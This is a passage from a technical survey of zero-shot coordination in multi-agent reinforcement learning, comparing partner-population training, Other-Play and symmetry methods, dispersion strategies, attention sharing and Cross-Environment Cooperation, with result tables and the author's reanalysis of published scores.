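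An agent needs a good response to every partner, but the same response may work for several partners. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, define a *coverage set* as a set of strategies that includes a best response to every possible partner. It is a *minimum coverage set* if removing any strategy would leave some partner without a best response in the set. The training population then needs only one partner for each strategy in the minimum set.

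In some tasks, a newcomer who joins n − 1 agents that trained together may face any of n! conventions but needs only n responses, one for each destination the team might leave free. With four agents, it takes 8.3 runs on average to cover every response, compared with 91 to cover every convention. With six agents, the averages are 14.7 and 5,153.

The saving depends on the task. When two agents must split ten destinations equally, there are 252 possible shares and each needs a different response, so meeting them all takes about 1,540 runs. In Lewis's signalling game, the receiver must decode each of the sender's n! codes differently, so there is no saving.

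Rahman and colleagues also show that the cross-play penalty can make methods such as LIPO miss conventions that score well with an existing partner's best response. Suppose a team earns a point for each of ten destinations visited. If two conventions differ only in that red and blue swap one destination each, a mixed pair still visits nine. The penalty then discourages including both conventions in the population, even though neither one's best response is perfect for the other.

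Rahman and colleagues' method, L-BRDiv, trains partners and responses together. Each partner must score at least a small margin higher with its own response than with any other, and each response must score at least that much higher with its own partner. Once a pair meets these conditions, it gains nothing from lowering its cross-play scores further. They report that the method produces more robust agents than earlier methods did, across a wider range of two-player tasks.

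If researchers know a task's symmetries, they can turn one partner into many by relabelling. Hammond and colleagues, who measured how much Hanabi agents rely on arbitrary conventions, also do this in a method called *symmetry-breaking augmentation*. The method randomly relabels what the new agent sees, then applies the reverse relabelling to its actions before they take effect. If red and green are swapped, a partner that stops at red appears to the new agent to stop at green. Swapping the labels for the new agent has the same effect as swapping them for the partner, so the method also works with partners that researchers cannot alter.

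Hammond and colleagues first tried this with a two-round version of the ten-lever game. In the second round, each player can see which lever the other pulled in the first. An agent could copy its partner's previous choice, but if its five training partners never use some of the levers, it may not learn to copy those. Relabelling the levers exposes the agent to all ten, and agents trained this way did better with new partners. In Hanabi, the method raised scores with unfamiliar partners by up to 17%.

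When four agents start from the same square, swapping any of them leaves the task unchanged, so relabelling one trained team could produce all 24 ways to divide four destinations. Relabelling can produce only conventions that a known symmetry connects to those of the original partners, and the new agent still has to learn how to respond to all of them.

**Learning a rule.** An agent doesn't have to train with every convention if it learns a rule that works with all of them. "Wait, then take the destination that the others leave" works with all n! conventions, and an agent might learn it from a few. But an agent that has only seen the north or east destination left free could instead learn separate habits for north and east. The rule also requires partners who commit to a destination. In the Dual Destination game, two agents that each wait for the other to choose stay where they are and score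 −100. Training with a population of stubborn partners can therefore produce a good follower that does poorly with another follower.

### When a larger population is not enough

Ni and colleagues tested how the size of the population affects learning in a small signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob sees the signal and guesses the number, earning 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong. Either player can also bail out for 0 points. After each round, Bob learns the number. There are 4! = 24 perfect codes.

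Researchers trained a set of Alices to behave differently from one another, kept some for testing, and trained a single Bob with populations of various sizes. They also tested an ensemble of several Bobs, each trained for particular Alices, with a method for choosing among them. The single Bob did about as well as the ensemble with small populations but fell behind as the population grew.

The single Bob could have learned each Alice's code during play, without knowing all 24 in advance. If he bails out the first time he sees each signal, remembers the number, and works out the last one by elimination, he misses about three rounds and scores about 13 out of 16 with any Alice who keeps to a perfect code. The difficulty seems to be learning this rule. Ni and colleagues think training settles too easily on a fixed strategy that does tolerably well with everyone, because adapting requires both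 memory and several different ways to play.

For Overcooked, they grouped the partners by their cross-play scores and trained a specialist for each group. They also trained one network per group to predict what its members would do next, such as pick up an onion, and a general network to do the same for partners from any group. When the agent meets a new partner, it starts with a random specialist. As the round goes on, it switches to the specialist for the group whose network's predictions are closest to the general network's.

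With a population of ten, the ensemble matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, Ni and colleagues varied the population from 5 to 75 and tested with 25 new partners. Larger populations helped both approaches, especially the ensemble. The test partners came from the same kind of training as the population, so these results are only weak evidence of how either approach would do with less similar partners. An ensemble also needs more specialists as the number of conventions grows. In the signalling game, it would need 24 to answer every code perfectly, while one Bob with a good memory can learn any code during play.

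### Partners written by a language model

PopGen, from October 2026, creates varied training partners from written descriptions instead of relying on chance. A language model first writes many descriptions of ways to play, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and selects the best. It then writes a program for each. A second model checks whether the program's play fits the description, and a third suggests corrections. On average, the finished programs fitted their descriptions in about two thirds of test rounds.

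Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with populations of four such programs and compared them with agents trained in other ways. The test partners were four hand-written programs for each task. In the meeting task with four landmarks, the highest possible reward is 2.

| Practice partners | Overcooked, average | Overcooked, hardest partner | Meeting, average | Meeting, hardest partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
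| Four self-play runs | 63 | 0 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 41 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 |
| CoMeDi | 86 | 11 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| PopGen | 121 | 31 | 1.70 | 1.41 |

The meeting results roughly match the coverage calculation. Four runs include all four landmarks only 9% of the time, and adding earlier versions of the same four agents doesn't supply any missing landmarks. An agent could do well by following its partner to any landmark, but the agents trained with self-play populations apparently hadn't learned to do this.

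The Overcooked comparison is harder to interpret. Teiletche and colleagues attribute the self-play populations' poor results to a lack of variety, since most of the agents concentrated on onions. But in all 20 self-play runs, serving soup rounded to 0% of the recorded actions. The agents earned rewards for intermediate steps and had hardly learned to complete the task, so they were poor practice partners whether or not their conventions varied. The populations of four were also far smaller than the 32 runs in the original Fictitious Co-Play experiment.

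PopGen's agents seem to have learned to do the work that their partner leaves. When the partner fetched onions, they fetched a dish and served, and when the partner took the dish, they fetched onions and cooked. They still did worse than CoMeDi's agents with the two test partners that only served soup. With one of these partners, they earned 53 points, compared with 141 for CoMeDi's agents.

Teiletche and colleagues also trained Overcooked agents with one to eight partner programs, keeping the amount of practice the same. Every agent trained with one or two programs failed with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the hardest partner rose to as much as 39. Adding the fourth program raised the overall average by 34%, and further programs made little difference. This kitchen has only a few separate jobs, so a handful of partners can cover them. Scores might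 not level off so soon in a task with hundreds of incompatible codes.

### Blocking parts of the task

Kang and colleagues produced varied partners in 2026 with *state blocking*, in which a training program picks a situation from earlier play and penalizes practice partners for getting close to it. Partners that must avoid different situations learn different ways to do the task. The new agent spends half of its practice with these partners and half with copies of itself. It earns the ordinary reward and receives no information about which situation is blocked. As training continues, the program becomes less likely to block situations that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate.

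They tested this in a game with four agents that start in the middle of a five-by-five grid and have to cover four goals. A team earns 10 points a step for covering all four, 5 for three, 2 for two and 1 for one. A round lasts 100 steps. In cross-play, one agent joins three from another training run.

| Method | Practice partners | Own partners | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | 990 | 77 |
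| Fictitious Co-Play | Ten self-play runs, each saved three times | 987 | 236 |
| MEP | Four agents rewarded for acting differently | 960 | 128 |
| GAMMA | Partners generated by a model of earlier play | 943 | 146 |
| E3T | Copies that make some random moves | 990 | 131 |
| State blocking | Copies, and agents that avoid a blocked situation | 982 | 957 |

The factorial growth in the number of conventions (4! = 24 here), which Kang and colleagues use to explain why the other methods failed, can't be the whole explanation. If runs pick conventions at random, a newcomer heads for the free goal a quarter of the time, and the team earns 990. The rest of the time, two agents head for the same goal. Even if those two blocked each other for the whole round, the other two would cover two goals and earn about 198. The average would be about 396, far above the 77 points that self-play agents earned.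 The agents must have disrupted one another in other ways, probably because they ended up in positions they had never seen.

Fictitious Co-Play also had enough examples. Ten runs have only a 35% chance of including a given one of the 24 conventions, but a 94% chance of including a team that leaves a given goal to the newcomer. State blocking may have succeeded because its agents met more conventions, had more practice in unusual positions, or both. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Kang and colleagues also chose the penalty strength and the number of blocked situations separately for each task.

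The method did well in Overcooked too. The scores below are with agents from other runs.

| Layout | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 168 |

In Counter Circuit, the score fell from 168 to 38 when Kang and colleagues removed the partners with blocked situations, and to 69 when they removed the copies, so the agent needed both kinds of practice. In a study with 40 people, state blocking scored higher than six other methods in all five standard kitchens. Of these tests, only the game with four goals has more than two agents, and Kang and colleagues didn't vary the team size. They suggest that larger teams, which may have more conventions, could need several blocked situations at once.

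## Using symmetry and chance instead of a convention

Training with many partners prepares an agent for other agents' conventions. In zero-shot coordination, all the designers use the same method, so they can also choose one that keeps arbitrary conventions from forming. Their agents must then rely on real differences within the task, on chance, and on what has already happened in the round.

### Other-Play

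Hu and colleagues proposed the best-known method of this kind, Other-Play. Where self-play maximizes J(π1, π2), Other-Play maximizes the average of

J(π1, φ(π2))

over all the known symmetries φ of the task, where φ(π2) is the second agent's strategy after relabelling. Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each round, the training program picks a random relabelling for each agent separately.
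2. Each agent sees the task through its own relabelling, and the program translates its moves back before they take effect.
3. The team earns the ordinary reward, and both agents learn from it.

In the Dual Destination game, one agent sees the grid upside down relative to the other in half of the rounds. If red has learned to go up and blue to go down, they separate only half the time, no better than any other pair of fixed choices. The rule "take the square on your left" fails too, because flipping an agent's view also swaps its left and right.

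Relabelling can also change which strategy is best. In the ten-lever game, two strangers must pull the same lever. Hu and colleagues lowered the reward for one lever from 1 point to 0.9.

| Lever the agent learns to pull | Reward with its training partner | Average reward after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine that pay 1 | 1 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| The one that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Relabelling can swap the nine equal levers with one another but not with the odd one. Across 30 training runs, Other-Play agents settled on the odd lever and coordinated perfectly with strangers. Self-play agents earned 1 point in training but failed with strangers. The odd lever would be the best choice at any payment above 0.11, which is far less than the other levers pay.

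Choosing the odd lever works only if the partner chooses it too. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that an agent trained with a population of self-play partners would learn to pick at random among the nine better levers. With those partners, choosing the odd lever earns nothing, while a random pick earns 0.11 on average.

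Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play to Hanabi by relabelling the colours. This raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25, or from 17.65 to 22.07 for agents that also had to predict which cards were ready to play. Self-play scores stayed close to 24 throughout. Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent.

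Some private codes survived relabelling. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't affect this code because it treats them all alike. Relabelling ingredients in OvercookedV2 left similar gaps.

### Several best answers

Other-Play can also have more than one best solution. On the five-by-five board for the Dual Destination game, one solution is for red to turn up or down on its first move while blue walks towards the centre. Blue sees which way red went and takes the other square. Both arrive in three steps and earn the full 191 points, even if one of them sees the grid upside down. A rule in which blue turns first is just as good. If a red agent that turns first is paired with a blue agent that turns first, they go the same way half the time.

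Treutlein and colleagues extended the relabelling to the agents themselves, which rules out roles based on being red or blue. They showed that ties can still remain. In their example, two agents each choose between two levers in two rounds. In each round, they earn 1 point if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before making the second.

At first, they can do no better than choose at random. If they fail to match, they choose at random again. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Under either plan, half the time they match at first and end with 2 points. The rest of the time they lose a point and then break even on average, so they average (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 points overall.

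An agent that repeats and an agent that switches do much worse together. After a successful first choice they always fail on the second, so they end with 0 points instead of 2, and they average −0.5 overall. No relabelling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch", so Other-Play never tests one plan against the other. Training runs produced both plans. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that ties between equally good plans like these, and not just imperfect training, explain why Other-Play left a gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi.

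Treutlein and colleagues propose a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several strategies with Other-Play, up to 32 in their tests, and keeps the one with the highest tie-breaking score. A neural network computes the scores, using random weights that all the designers generate from the same seed. Before scoring, the program renames the levers in order of appearance, so repeating a choice always becomes "0, 0" and switching always becomes "0, 1". They prove that Other-Play with tie-breaking is the best possible method when designers share an algorithm but no labels. In two small games, it brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical maximum.

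They then argue against their own solution, because agreeing on a random network is much like agreeing that red goes up, the kind of agreement zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. A shared preference for simple strategies would be less arbitrary and would favour repeating.

In Treutlein and colleagues' other game, even a sensible tie-breaking rule doesn't help. One agent has an extra job in the last round, so the agents are not interchangeable. The best Other-Play strategies use this difference to have one particular agent change levers after a mismatch, but choosing the other agent would work equally well. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both agents to choose at random. Doing so scores lower, so no method that maximizes the Other-Play score will find that strategy.

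They suggest letting designers share high-level ideas but not seeds, settings or code, though they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. Wolski and colleagues came fairly close to this when they paired agents trained with different versions of the code.

### Learning the symmetries

Other-Play needs a list of the task's symmetries. Hanabi's colour symmetries are easy to list, but finding every symmetry of a large task can take too much computation. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with relabellings that agents learn from practice. An *expected return symmetry* is a relabelling of actions and observations that turns every optimal self-play strategy into another optimal one. The strategies must occasionally try every action, so that the relabelling also has to work in unusual situations.

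Such a relabelling may change the task. Suppose two agents earn a point immediately if both choose option 0, and earn it one step later if both choose option 1. Swapping the options changes when the reward arrives, so the swap isn't a symmetry of the task. But the total reward is the same, and separate training runs can settle on either option. Other-Play with the task's own symmetries would not account for this conflict between runs, while expected return symmetries include the swap.

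For Hanabi, each of five independent agents learned its own relabellings. An agent first trained six strategies by self-play, then held them fixed and picked 64 random swaps of two actions. For each swap, a network learned how to relabel what the players see so that the six strategies still scored well. The agent used the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score for Other-Play.

| Training | Own partner | Other runs |
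|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-Play with all 120 colour relabellings | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Eleven approximate relabellings did far better than 120 exact ones, which suggests that most of the remaining conflicts had little to do with colour names.

The result in OvercookedV2 is less impressive. In the simple kitchen where a button can reveal the recipe, learned relabellings raised the average score with strangers from 6.7 to 15.8, but the score with an agent's own partner fell from 162 to 28. The gain with strangers was less than the points for one correct dish per round. The gap between self-play and cross-play shrank mainly because the agents did worse with their own partners.

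Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that learned relabellings also can't settle the choice between repeating and switching in the two-lever game. Adding a third lever removes the tie. If the agents match, repeating is better than switching, because switching would leave them two levers to choose between. If they don't match, both can next pull the one lever that neither has pulled. With 1 point for each match and none for a mismatch, they average 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3 points over two rounds.

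### Making use of precedents

The unused third lever stands out only because of what the agents happened to do. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) analyzes repeated coordination games of this sort, in which the players want the same thing but don't know how their partner will choose among several equally good options. In its examples, players use precedents to achieve and maintain coordination, and sometimes choose an inferior option early on in the hope of creating a useful precedent.

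In *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem*, Alpern and Reyniers (2002) describe a similar trade-off, in which the option with the lower immediate chance of success is faster on average. Two people who want to meet are at different places out of five. If each goes at random to one of the two places they have already used, they have a 1/2 chance of meeting on each try, so they need two tries on average. If each goes at random to one of the three unused places, they have only a 1/3 chance of meeting, but a failure leaves exactly one place that neither has visited. They can meet there on the next try, so the average is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 tries.

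People manage this in simple cases. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2014) builds on Haller and Crawford's work. A 2012 version of the paper describes experiments by Blume and Gneezy in which many participants played a two-round game optimally when it had three options, but most did not when it had nine. Some of those who didn't couldn't work out the best strategy, while others could but didn't trust their partner to do the same.

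### Randomizing until the agents separate

Suppose two interchangeable agents stand on the same destination and need to separate. They follow the same rule and see the same situation, so if the rule is deterministic, they make the same move at every step and never separate. They have to randomize, and once they separate, they can keep the division that worked.

Suppose a try succeeds with probability p, and a failure leaves the agents where they began. The average number of tries, T, then satisfies

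T = 1 + (1 − p)T, so T = 1/p.

If each of two agents chooses between two destinations by tossing a coin, they separate with probability 1/2, so they need two tries on average. A biased coin would be slower, because if each agent picks the first destination with probability x, they separate with probability 2x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2.

Randomizing loses the team few points in the Dual Destination game. On the five-by-five board, two agents that pick squares at random clash on arrival half the time. After a clash, each can toss a coin to decide whether to stay or cross to the other square, which is two steps away. This separates them half the time, so resolving a clash takes two tries on average, or four steps. Because only half of the rounds begin with a clash, the average delay over all rounds is two steps. At 3 points per step, the team averages 185 points, compared with 45.5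 for agents from separate runs that follow fixed plans.

Agents do even better if they randomize when they turn. Each agent has to make three moves, one of them vertical, and it chooses at random whether the vertical move comes first, second or third. If its partner has already turned, it takes the other square. Otherwise it picks a direction at random. The agents turn at the same moment a third of the time and go the same way in half of those cases, so they avoid a clash in five rounds out of six without losing a step. If they settle the remaining clashes with coin tosses on arrival, they average 189 points.

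### Larger teams

In *Dispersion Games*, Grenager, Powers and Shoham (2002) named the general class of games in which any number of agents want to spread out as evenly as possible over the available options. Their examples include sharing work among computers and dividing roles in a team of robots. They also compared several learning strategies for such games.

If n agents pick among n destinations at random and all redraw after every failure, each try succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ, so they need nⁿ/n! tries on average. That is 27/6 = 4.5 tries for three agents and 3,125/120 ≈ 26 for five. The number of tries grows much more slowly than the number of divisions, but it still more than doubles with each extra agent.

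Alpern and Reyniers study a better rule. An agent that is alone at its destination stays there, and the others redraw among the remaining destinations. With three agents, the first draw can have three results:

- With probability 2/9, all three are at different destinations and have finished.
- With probability 2/3, one agent is alone and two share a destination. The two then need two more tries on average to separate.
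- With probability 1/9, all three are at the same destination and have to start again.

The average number of tries therefore satisfies

T = 1 + 2/3 × 2 + 1/9 × T,

which gives T = 21/8 = 2.625. The same method gives the averages for larger teams, counting the first draw as a try.

| Agents | Ways to divide the destinations | Tries if everyone redraws | Tries if agents that are alone stay |
|---|---|---|---|
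| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 2.625 |
| 4 | 24 | 10.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 120 | 26.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 720 | 64.8 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 2,756 | 4.8 |

The last column grows slowly because each try leaves fewer agents searching. In a large group, about 37% of the agents that redraw end up alone each time. Doubling the team adds only about one and a half tries. Six agents that share this rule separate in about four tries on average, whereas a partner population would need an average of 5,153 training runs to include every convention for six agents.

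However, the agents must be able to see which destinations have exactly one occupant. Players in the games that Kuzmics and colleagues study don't get this information. Each of n players asks for one of n different sums of money, and they are paid only if all the requests differ. After a failure, they learn only that they failed, so everyone has to redraw, and the chance of success stays at n!/nⁿ in every round. Without the missing information, five agents need an average of 26 tries instead of 3.5.

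These players also compete, since some requests pay more than others. If whoever first gets the larger sum keeps it in every later round, both players will tend to ask for it, which delays agreement. Kuzmics and colleagues predict that patient players will choose almost evenly among the requests until they succeed and then take turns. Caltech students in groups of two and three did this. They almost always earned nearly equal amounts, and whenever they took turns, each player moved up to the next larger sum. A team with one shared reward has no such conflict, so it can keep the first division that works.

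### Improving on the simple rule

Among rules in which lone agents always stay, the simple one, in which the rest redraw evenly, is the fastest possible for two or three agents. Alpern and Reyniers prove that larger teams can do better by using the sizes of the crowds. Suppose five agents have drawn two destinations, with three agents at one and two at the other. Because the groups happen to differ in size, the group of three can redraw among the three empty destinations while the group of two redraws between the two occupied ones. This takes a further 2.4 tries on average, compared with 3.5 if all five redraw freely.

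Two agents that share a numbering of the destinations can meet by both going to number 1. But Alpern and Reyniers show that numbering the destinations doesn't help up to three interchangeable agents separate any faster, because they all read the same numbers and follow the same rule. Numbering begins to help when there are four agents.

Staying put can also be a mistake when the agents have different abilities. Imagine four agents and four destinations in a circle, where each agent can reach only two neighbouring destinations:

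| Agent | Destinations it can reach | Current destination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 and 1 | 1 |

Agents 2 and 3 are alone, so both stay. But no other agent can reach destination 3, so the team never finishes. In this case, a lone agent must sometimes give up its place, even though this can undo progress.

Randomizing also requires a training method that can learn random strategies. An ordinary cooperative task has at least one best joint strategy that is deterministic, so some methods look only for deterministic strategies. Treutlein and colleagues show that this is no longer enough once the relabellings include swapping the agents. Two copies of an agent that always picks its highest-rated move can collide forever, even if they learned sensible probabilities in training.

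### Reading each other's attention

In October 2026, Benintendi and colleagues introduced MATE, which gives Other-Play agents something to coordinate on during the task. Each agent has an *attention map*, a grid of weights that shows which parts of the scene its network attends to. At every step, an agent receives its partner's map from the previous step. Training also penalizes an agent unless it attends to relevant objects that its partner will soon attend to.

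In one test, two agents must pick the same one of five cards. They have seven steps to deliberate before choosing privately. The cards' positions and colours are relabelled separately for each agent, so the agents can't coordinate by choosing the leftmost or green card. Agents choosing at random would match 20% of the time.

| Method | Own partner | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 100% | about 20% |
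| Other-Play | about 20% | about 20% |
| MATE | 87% | 82% |

Other-Play prevents the agents from always choosing green, but gives them no other way to agree. MATE lets them converge on a card as they deliberate. All three of its parts were necessary. Agents succeeded only with their own partners without the relabelling, and did no better than chance with strangers if either the partner's map or the training penalty was missing.

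A simple randomizing rule could do even better if each agent could see which card its partner was considering. Both agents would start with a random card. After each mismatch, each would pick at random between the two cards they had just chosen, and once they matched, they would keep that card. After seven steps and the final choice, they would fail less than 1% of the time. MATE's agents had to learn to send and read such a signal through their attention maps, which may explain why they did worse.

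MATE also did best in a foraging game in which two agents must collect each apple together. With strangers it scored 0.446, compared with 0.229 for self-play. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen of OvercookedV2, it scored 132 with strangers, compared with 117 (±11) for Other-Play and 125 (±14) for self-play with a large bonus for randomness, so its advantage there is uncertain. The cooks' views overlapped for only 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how often they could use each other's maps.

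The method requires an agent to see a map of its partner's attention, in a form it can match to its own view of the scene. Cars from different manufacturers don't normally share such maps, and Benintendi and colleagues haven't tested whether a person's gaze could replace them. Training also requires a list of symmetries and a program that detects the relevant objects.

All three tests also reward agents for focusing on the same thing. Agents that divide destinations need to focus on different ones, and two agents that each avoid the other's target could keep switching targets at the same time. Benintendi and colleagues suggest dividing work by training agents to avoid each other's focus, but leave this to future research.

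## Varying the environment instead of the partner

Other-Play relabels a single task so that agents can't rely on its arbitrary features, whereas Jha and colleagues changed the task itself. In their method, *Cross-Environment Cooperation* (CEC), an agent practises only with a copy of itself, but the layout changes at random every round. The idea is that an agent that has to cooperate in many layouts will learn general habits of cooperation that also work with unfamiliar partners.

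Let S(π1, π2, m) be the total reward that strategies π1 and π2 earn together in layout m. Population training and CEC both look for a strategy π that does well on average, but they average over different things:

| Method | What π maximizes | What varies in training |
|---|---|---|
| Population training | The average of S(πi, π, m) over partners πi | The partner |
| CEC | The average of S(π, π, mi) over layouts mi | The layout |

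Population training needs a new set of partners for each layout, whereas CEC trains one agent for all layouts. Jha and colleagues also expected population training to produce brittle agents. A red agent might learn to go up when blue goes down and vice versa, but this rule doesn't help if the green squares are on the left and right instead.

### The Dual Destination results

For the Dual Destination game, Jha and colleagues randomized the positions of the agents and the green squares at the start of every round. They excluded the original layout from CEC's training. The self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents trained only on that layout, so CEC was the only method tested on it without having trained on it.

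Scores in this experiment are rewards divided by 200, so perfect play in the original layout earns 191/200 = 0.955. CEC agents scored 0.931 there (standard error 0.013) with partners from other training runs. That is about 186 points, five fewer than perfect play. A team would lose that much by arriving 1.6 steps late on average, or by failing completely in fewer than 2% of rounds. Self-play agents did badly with unfamiliar partners, and Fictitious Co-Play agents scored between self-play and CEC agents.

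On 100 new random layouts, CEC scored 0.966 with new partners. The score can exceed 0.955 because many random layouts start the agents closer to the squares. Fictitious Co-Play agents failed on these layouts, even though they could adapt to new partners on the original layout. CEC used no more computation than ordinary self-play on a single layout.

CEC agents need some memory, which comes from an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next. When Jha and colleagues removed it, the agents never reached a positive reward in 300 million training steps. They failed even with copies of themselves, so the result doesn't show that CEC agents use memory to learn about their partners.

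In another version, each agent could see only the three-by-three area around it instead of the whole five-by-five board. With new partners in new layouts, CEC scored 0.74, population training 0.61 and self-play 0.03. The 0.61 is surprising, given how badly population training did in new layouts when agents could see everything. Perhaps an agent with a narrow view has to learn to search for the squares, while one that sees the whole board can learn to walk to fixed positions.

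### Four solutions instead of two

Jha and colleagues then added two pink squares. The team now earns its reward when the agents stand on the two green squares or on the two pink ones. In the fixed layout, all the squares are equally far from both agents, so there are four best solutions: two colours, with two ways to divide the squares of each. These are the scores with new partners:

| Training | Fixed layout | New layouts |
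|---|---|---|
| CEC | 0.404 | 0.446 |
| Population training | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| Self-play | 0.083 | 0.004 |

If each self-play run picks one of the four solutions at random, red from one run and blue from another should fit one time in four. The 0.083 figure is an average reward, and the success rate it implies depends on the reward for a failed round. It therefore doesn't show by itself that the agents did three times worse than chance.

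By the rules of the game, a team that never succeeds loses 100 points, or −0.5 after dividing by 200. Fitting one time in four would then give

0.25 × 0.955 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.14,

so the self-play agents did better than mismatch alone predicts. However, two methods scored almost exactly zero in new layouts, where they mostly failed. This would be an odd coincidence if failures counted as −0.5, so the published scores may treat a failed round as zero. In that case, fitting one time in four gives 0.24, and the agents did worse than mismatch predicts.

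The next table assumes that every round is either perfect or a complete failure.

| Training | Score | Success rate if a failure is −0.5 | Success rate if a failure is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEC | 0.404 | 62% | 42% |
| Population training | 0.251 | 52% | 26% |
| Self-play | 0.083 | 40% | 9% |

Choosing between these readings requires knowing how many seeds were involved and how well the self-play agents did with their own partners. Jha and colleagues report neither for this test. With only a few seeds, the success rate can take almost any value. In the meeting task with four landmarks, Teiletche and colleagues trained five groups of four self-play pairs. In one group all four pairs favoured the western landmark, and in another each pair favoured a different one. If each pair always went to its favourite, agents would succeed with every stranger in the first group and with none in the second.

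Suppose there were six training runs with different seeds, as in the Overcooked tests by Jha and colleagues. With only four solutions to choose from, at least two of the 15 pairs of runs must agree, so competent agents would succeed at least 13% of the time. A success rate of 9% would mean that something besides conflicting conventions was going wrong, such as weak play. A rate of 40% would be six of the 15 pairs. If the runs chose at random among the four solutions, at least six pairs would agree 18% of the time, so a 40% rate would be compatible with random choice but wouldn't confirm it.

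CEC's own scores fell by more than half when the pink squares were added, from 0.931 to 0.404 in the fixed layout and from 0.966 to 0.446 in new ones. Jha and colleagues call this a slight reduction, which seems to understate it. We would expect a drop of about this size if failures count as zero and CEC agents can divide two squares of the same colour with a stranger but agree on the colour only half the time. A rule such as "always go to green" works in every layout, so moving the squares around does little to stop agents from learning it.

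### Raising the number of destinations

Going from two solutions to four doesn't test factorial growth, because the number of solutions in this game grows linearly. With c colours there are 2c solutions, so adding colours gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, whereas n agents can divide n destinations in n! ways, which gives 2, 6, 24 and 120 as n goes from 2 to 5. Adding a colour also changes the kind of problem, because the agents must now choose the same colour as well as different squares. Whatever the formula, two sizes would be too few to show how performance changes with the number of solutions.

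A proper test would add one agent and one destination at a time, train several runs at each size, and mix agents from different runs. No published experiment appears to do this, though three come close.

*HM3D-M3* (2026) raises the number of goals step by step in a task where agents search buildings for objects. With three agents, the success rate fell from 55.0% for one goal to 31.7% for nine. The paper attributes the decline to the team's fixed shared budget, since every additional goal uses up some of it. Perception problems also caused many of the failures. The system missed 59.0% of all goals, but only 8.3% were goals that no agent ever claimed. In 25.7% of cases, the detector responded but the agent failed to stop within a metre of the right object. The experiment measures how one system performs as the number of goals grows, and it does not combine agents from separate training runs.

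*Coordination Matters* (2026) varied the number of tasks, the number of agents and the size of the space, one at a time, and recorded how often agents chose the same task. Adding agents generally led to more conflicts over tasks, and each agent took on a narrower range of them. The total reward could improve even while agents duplicated more of each other's work, so reward alone is not a reliable measure of how well a growing team divides its work. The agents in each team had learned together, so these comparisons don't measure clashes between conventions from different runs.

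Kang and colleagues built a game that mixes agents from different training runs and has 24 ways to divide four goals among four agents. However, they tested only that size, and they left out CEC because it requires changing the environment. CEC therefore has no result on a task with more than two agents, where factorial growth would begin to matter.

### Why varied layouts might help

Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC agents learn general norms, such as keeping out of a partner's way. A more specific explanation, still an inference, is that most random layouts have only one best division. The original layout is unusual because both agents are equally far from both squares. When the distances differ, one division is usually faster, and training rewards it in every run.

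Suppose red starts in the middle of the left edge of a five-by-five board, blue starts in the middle of the right edge, and the two green squares are placed at random in the other 23 cells. In 211 of the 253 possible placements (83%), one division gets both agents into place sooner than the other. The remaining 42 are ties. CEC also randomizes the agents' starting positions, which would change the exact numbers.

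An agent that has learned to pick the faster division can also break a tie. Suppose red and blue start at equal distances from both squares, and red takes a step up while blue steps towards the centre. Red is now two steps from the upper square and four from the lower one, while blue is two steps from each. Both agents can see that "red up, blue down" is now the faster division. If both step up at the same time, the tie remains, and some randomness in their moves has to break it.

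CEC agents averaged 186 points in the original layout, which fits this account. Agents that picked squares at random and tossed coins to resolve clashes would average 185, and agents that also randomized when they turned would average 189. Other strategies could produce the same score, so the match is suggestive at best.

A serious objection is that the incentive to choose the faster division is small. On average over the 253 placements, the slower division takes 1.8 more steps and earns 5.5 fewer points. Two agents that ignored the distances and followed a rule like "red takes the upper square" would choose the slower division about half the time and lose less than 3 points a round on average. Neither agent could do better by changing only its own square, because both would then go to the same one. As in the layout with one square moved, a small advantage may do little to push learners from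 one convention to another.

The distances could still matter early in training, before the agents have a convention. Agents that wander at random usually reach nearby squares sooner than distant ones, so more of their first rewards come from the faster division. A network that learns from thousands of layouts at once might then become generally more likely to choose the faster division.

Random layouts also put agents in unusual situations. Gessler and colleagues found in Overcooked that practising from such situations can improve cross-play a great deal, even if agents never train with an unfamiliar partner. CEC's random starting positions would include many with both agents close to the same square, which is where agents with clashing conventions end up.

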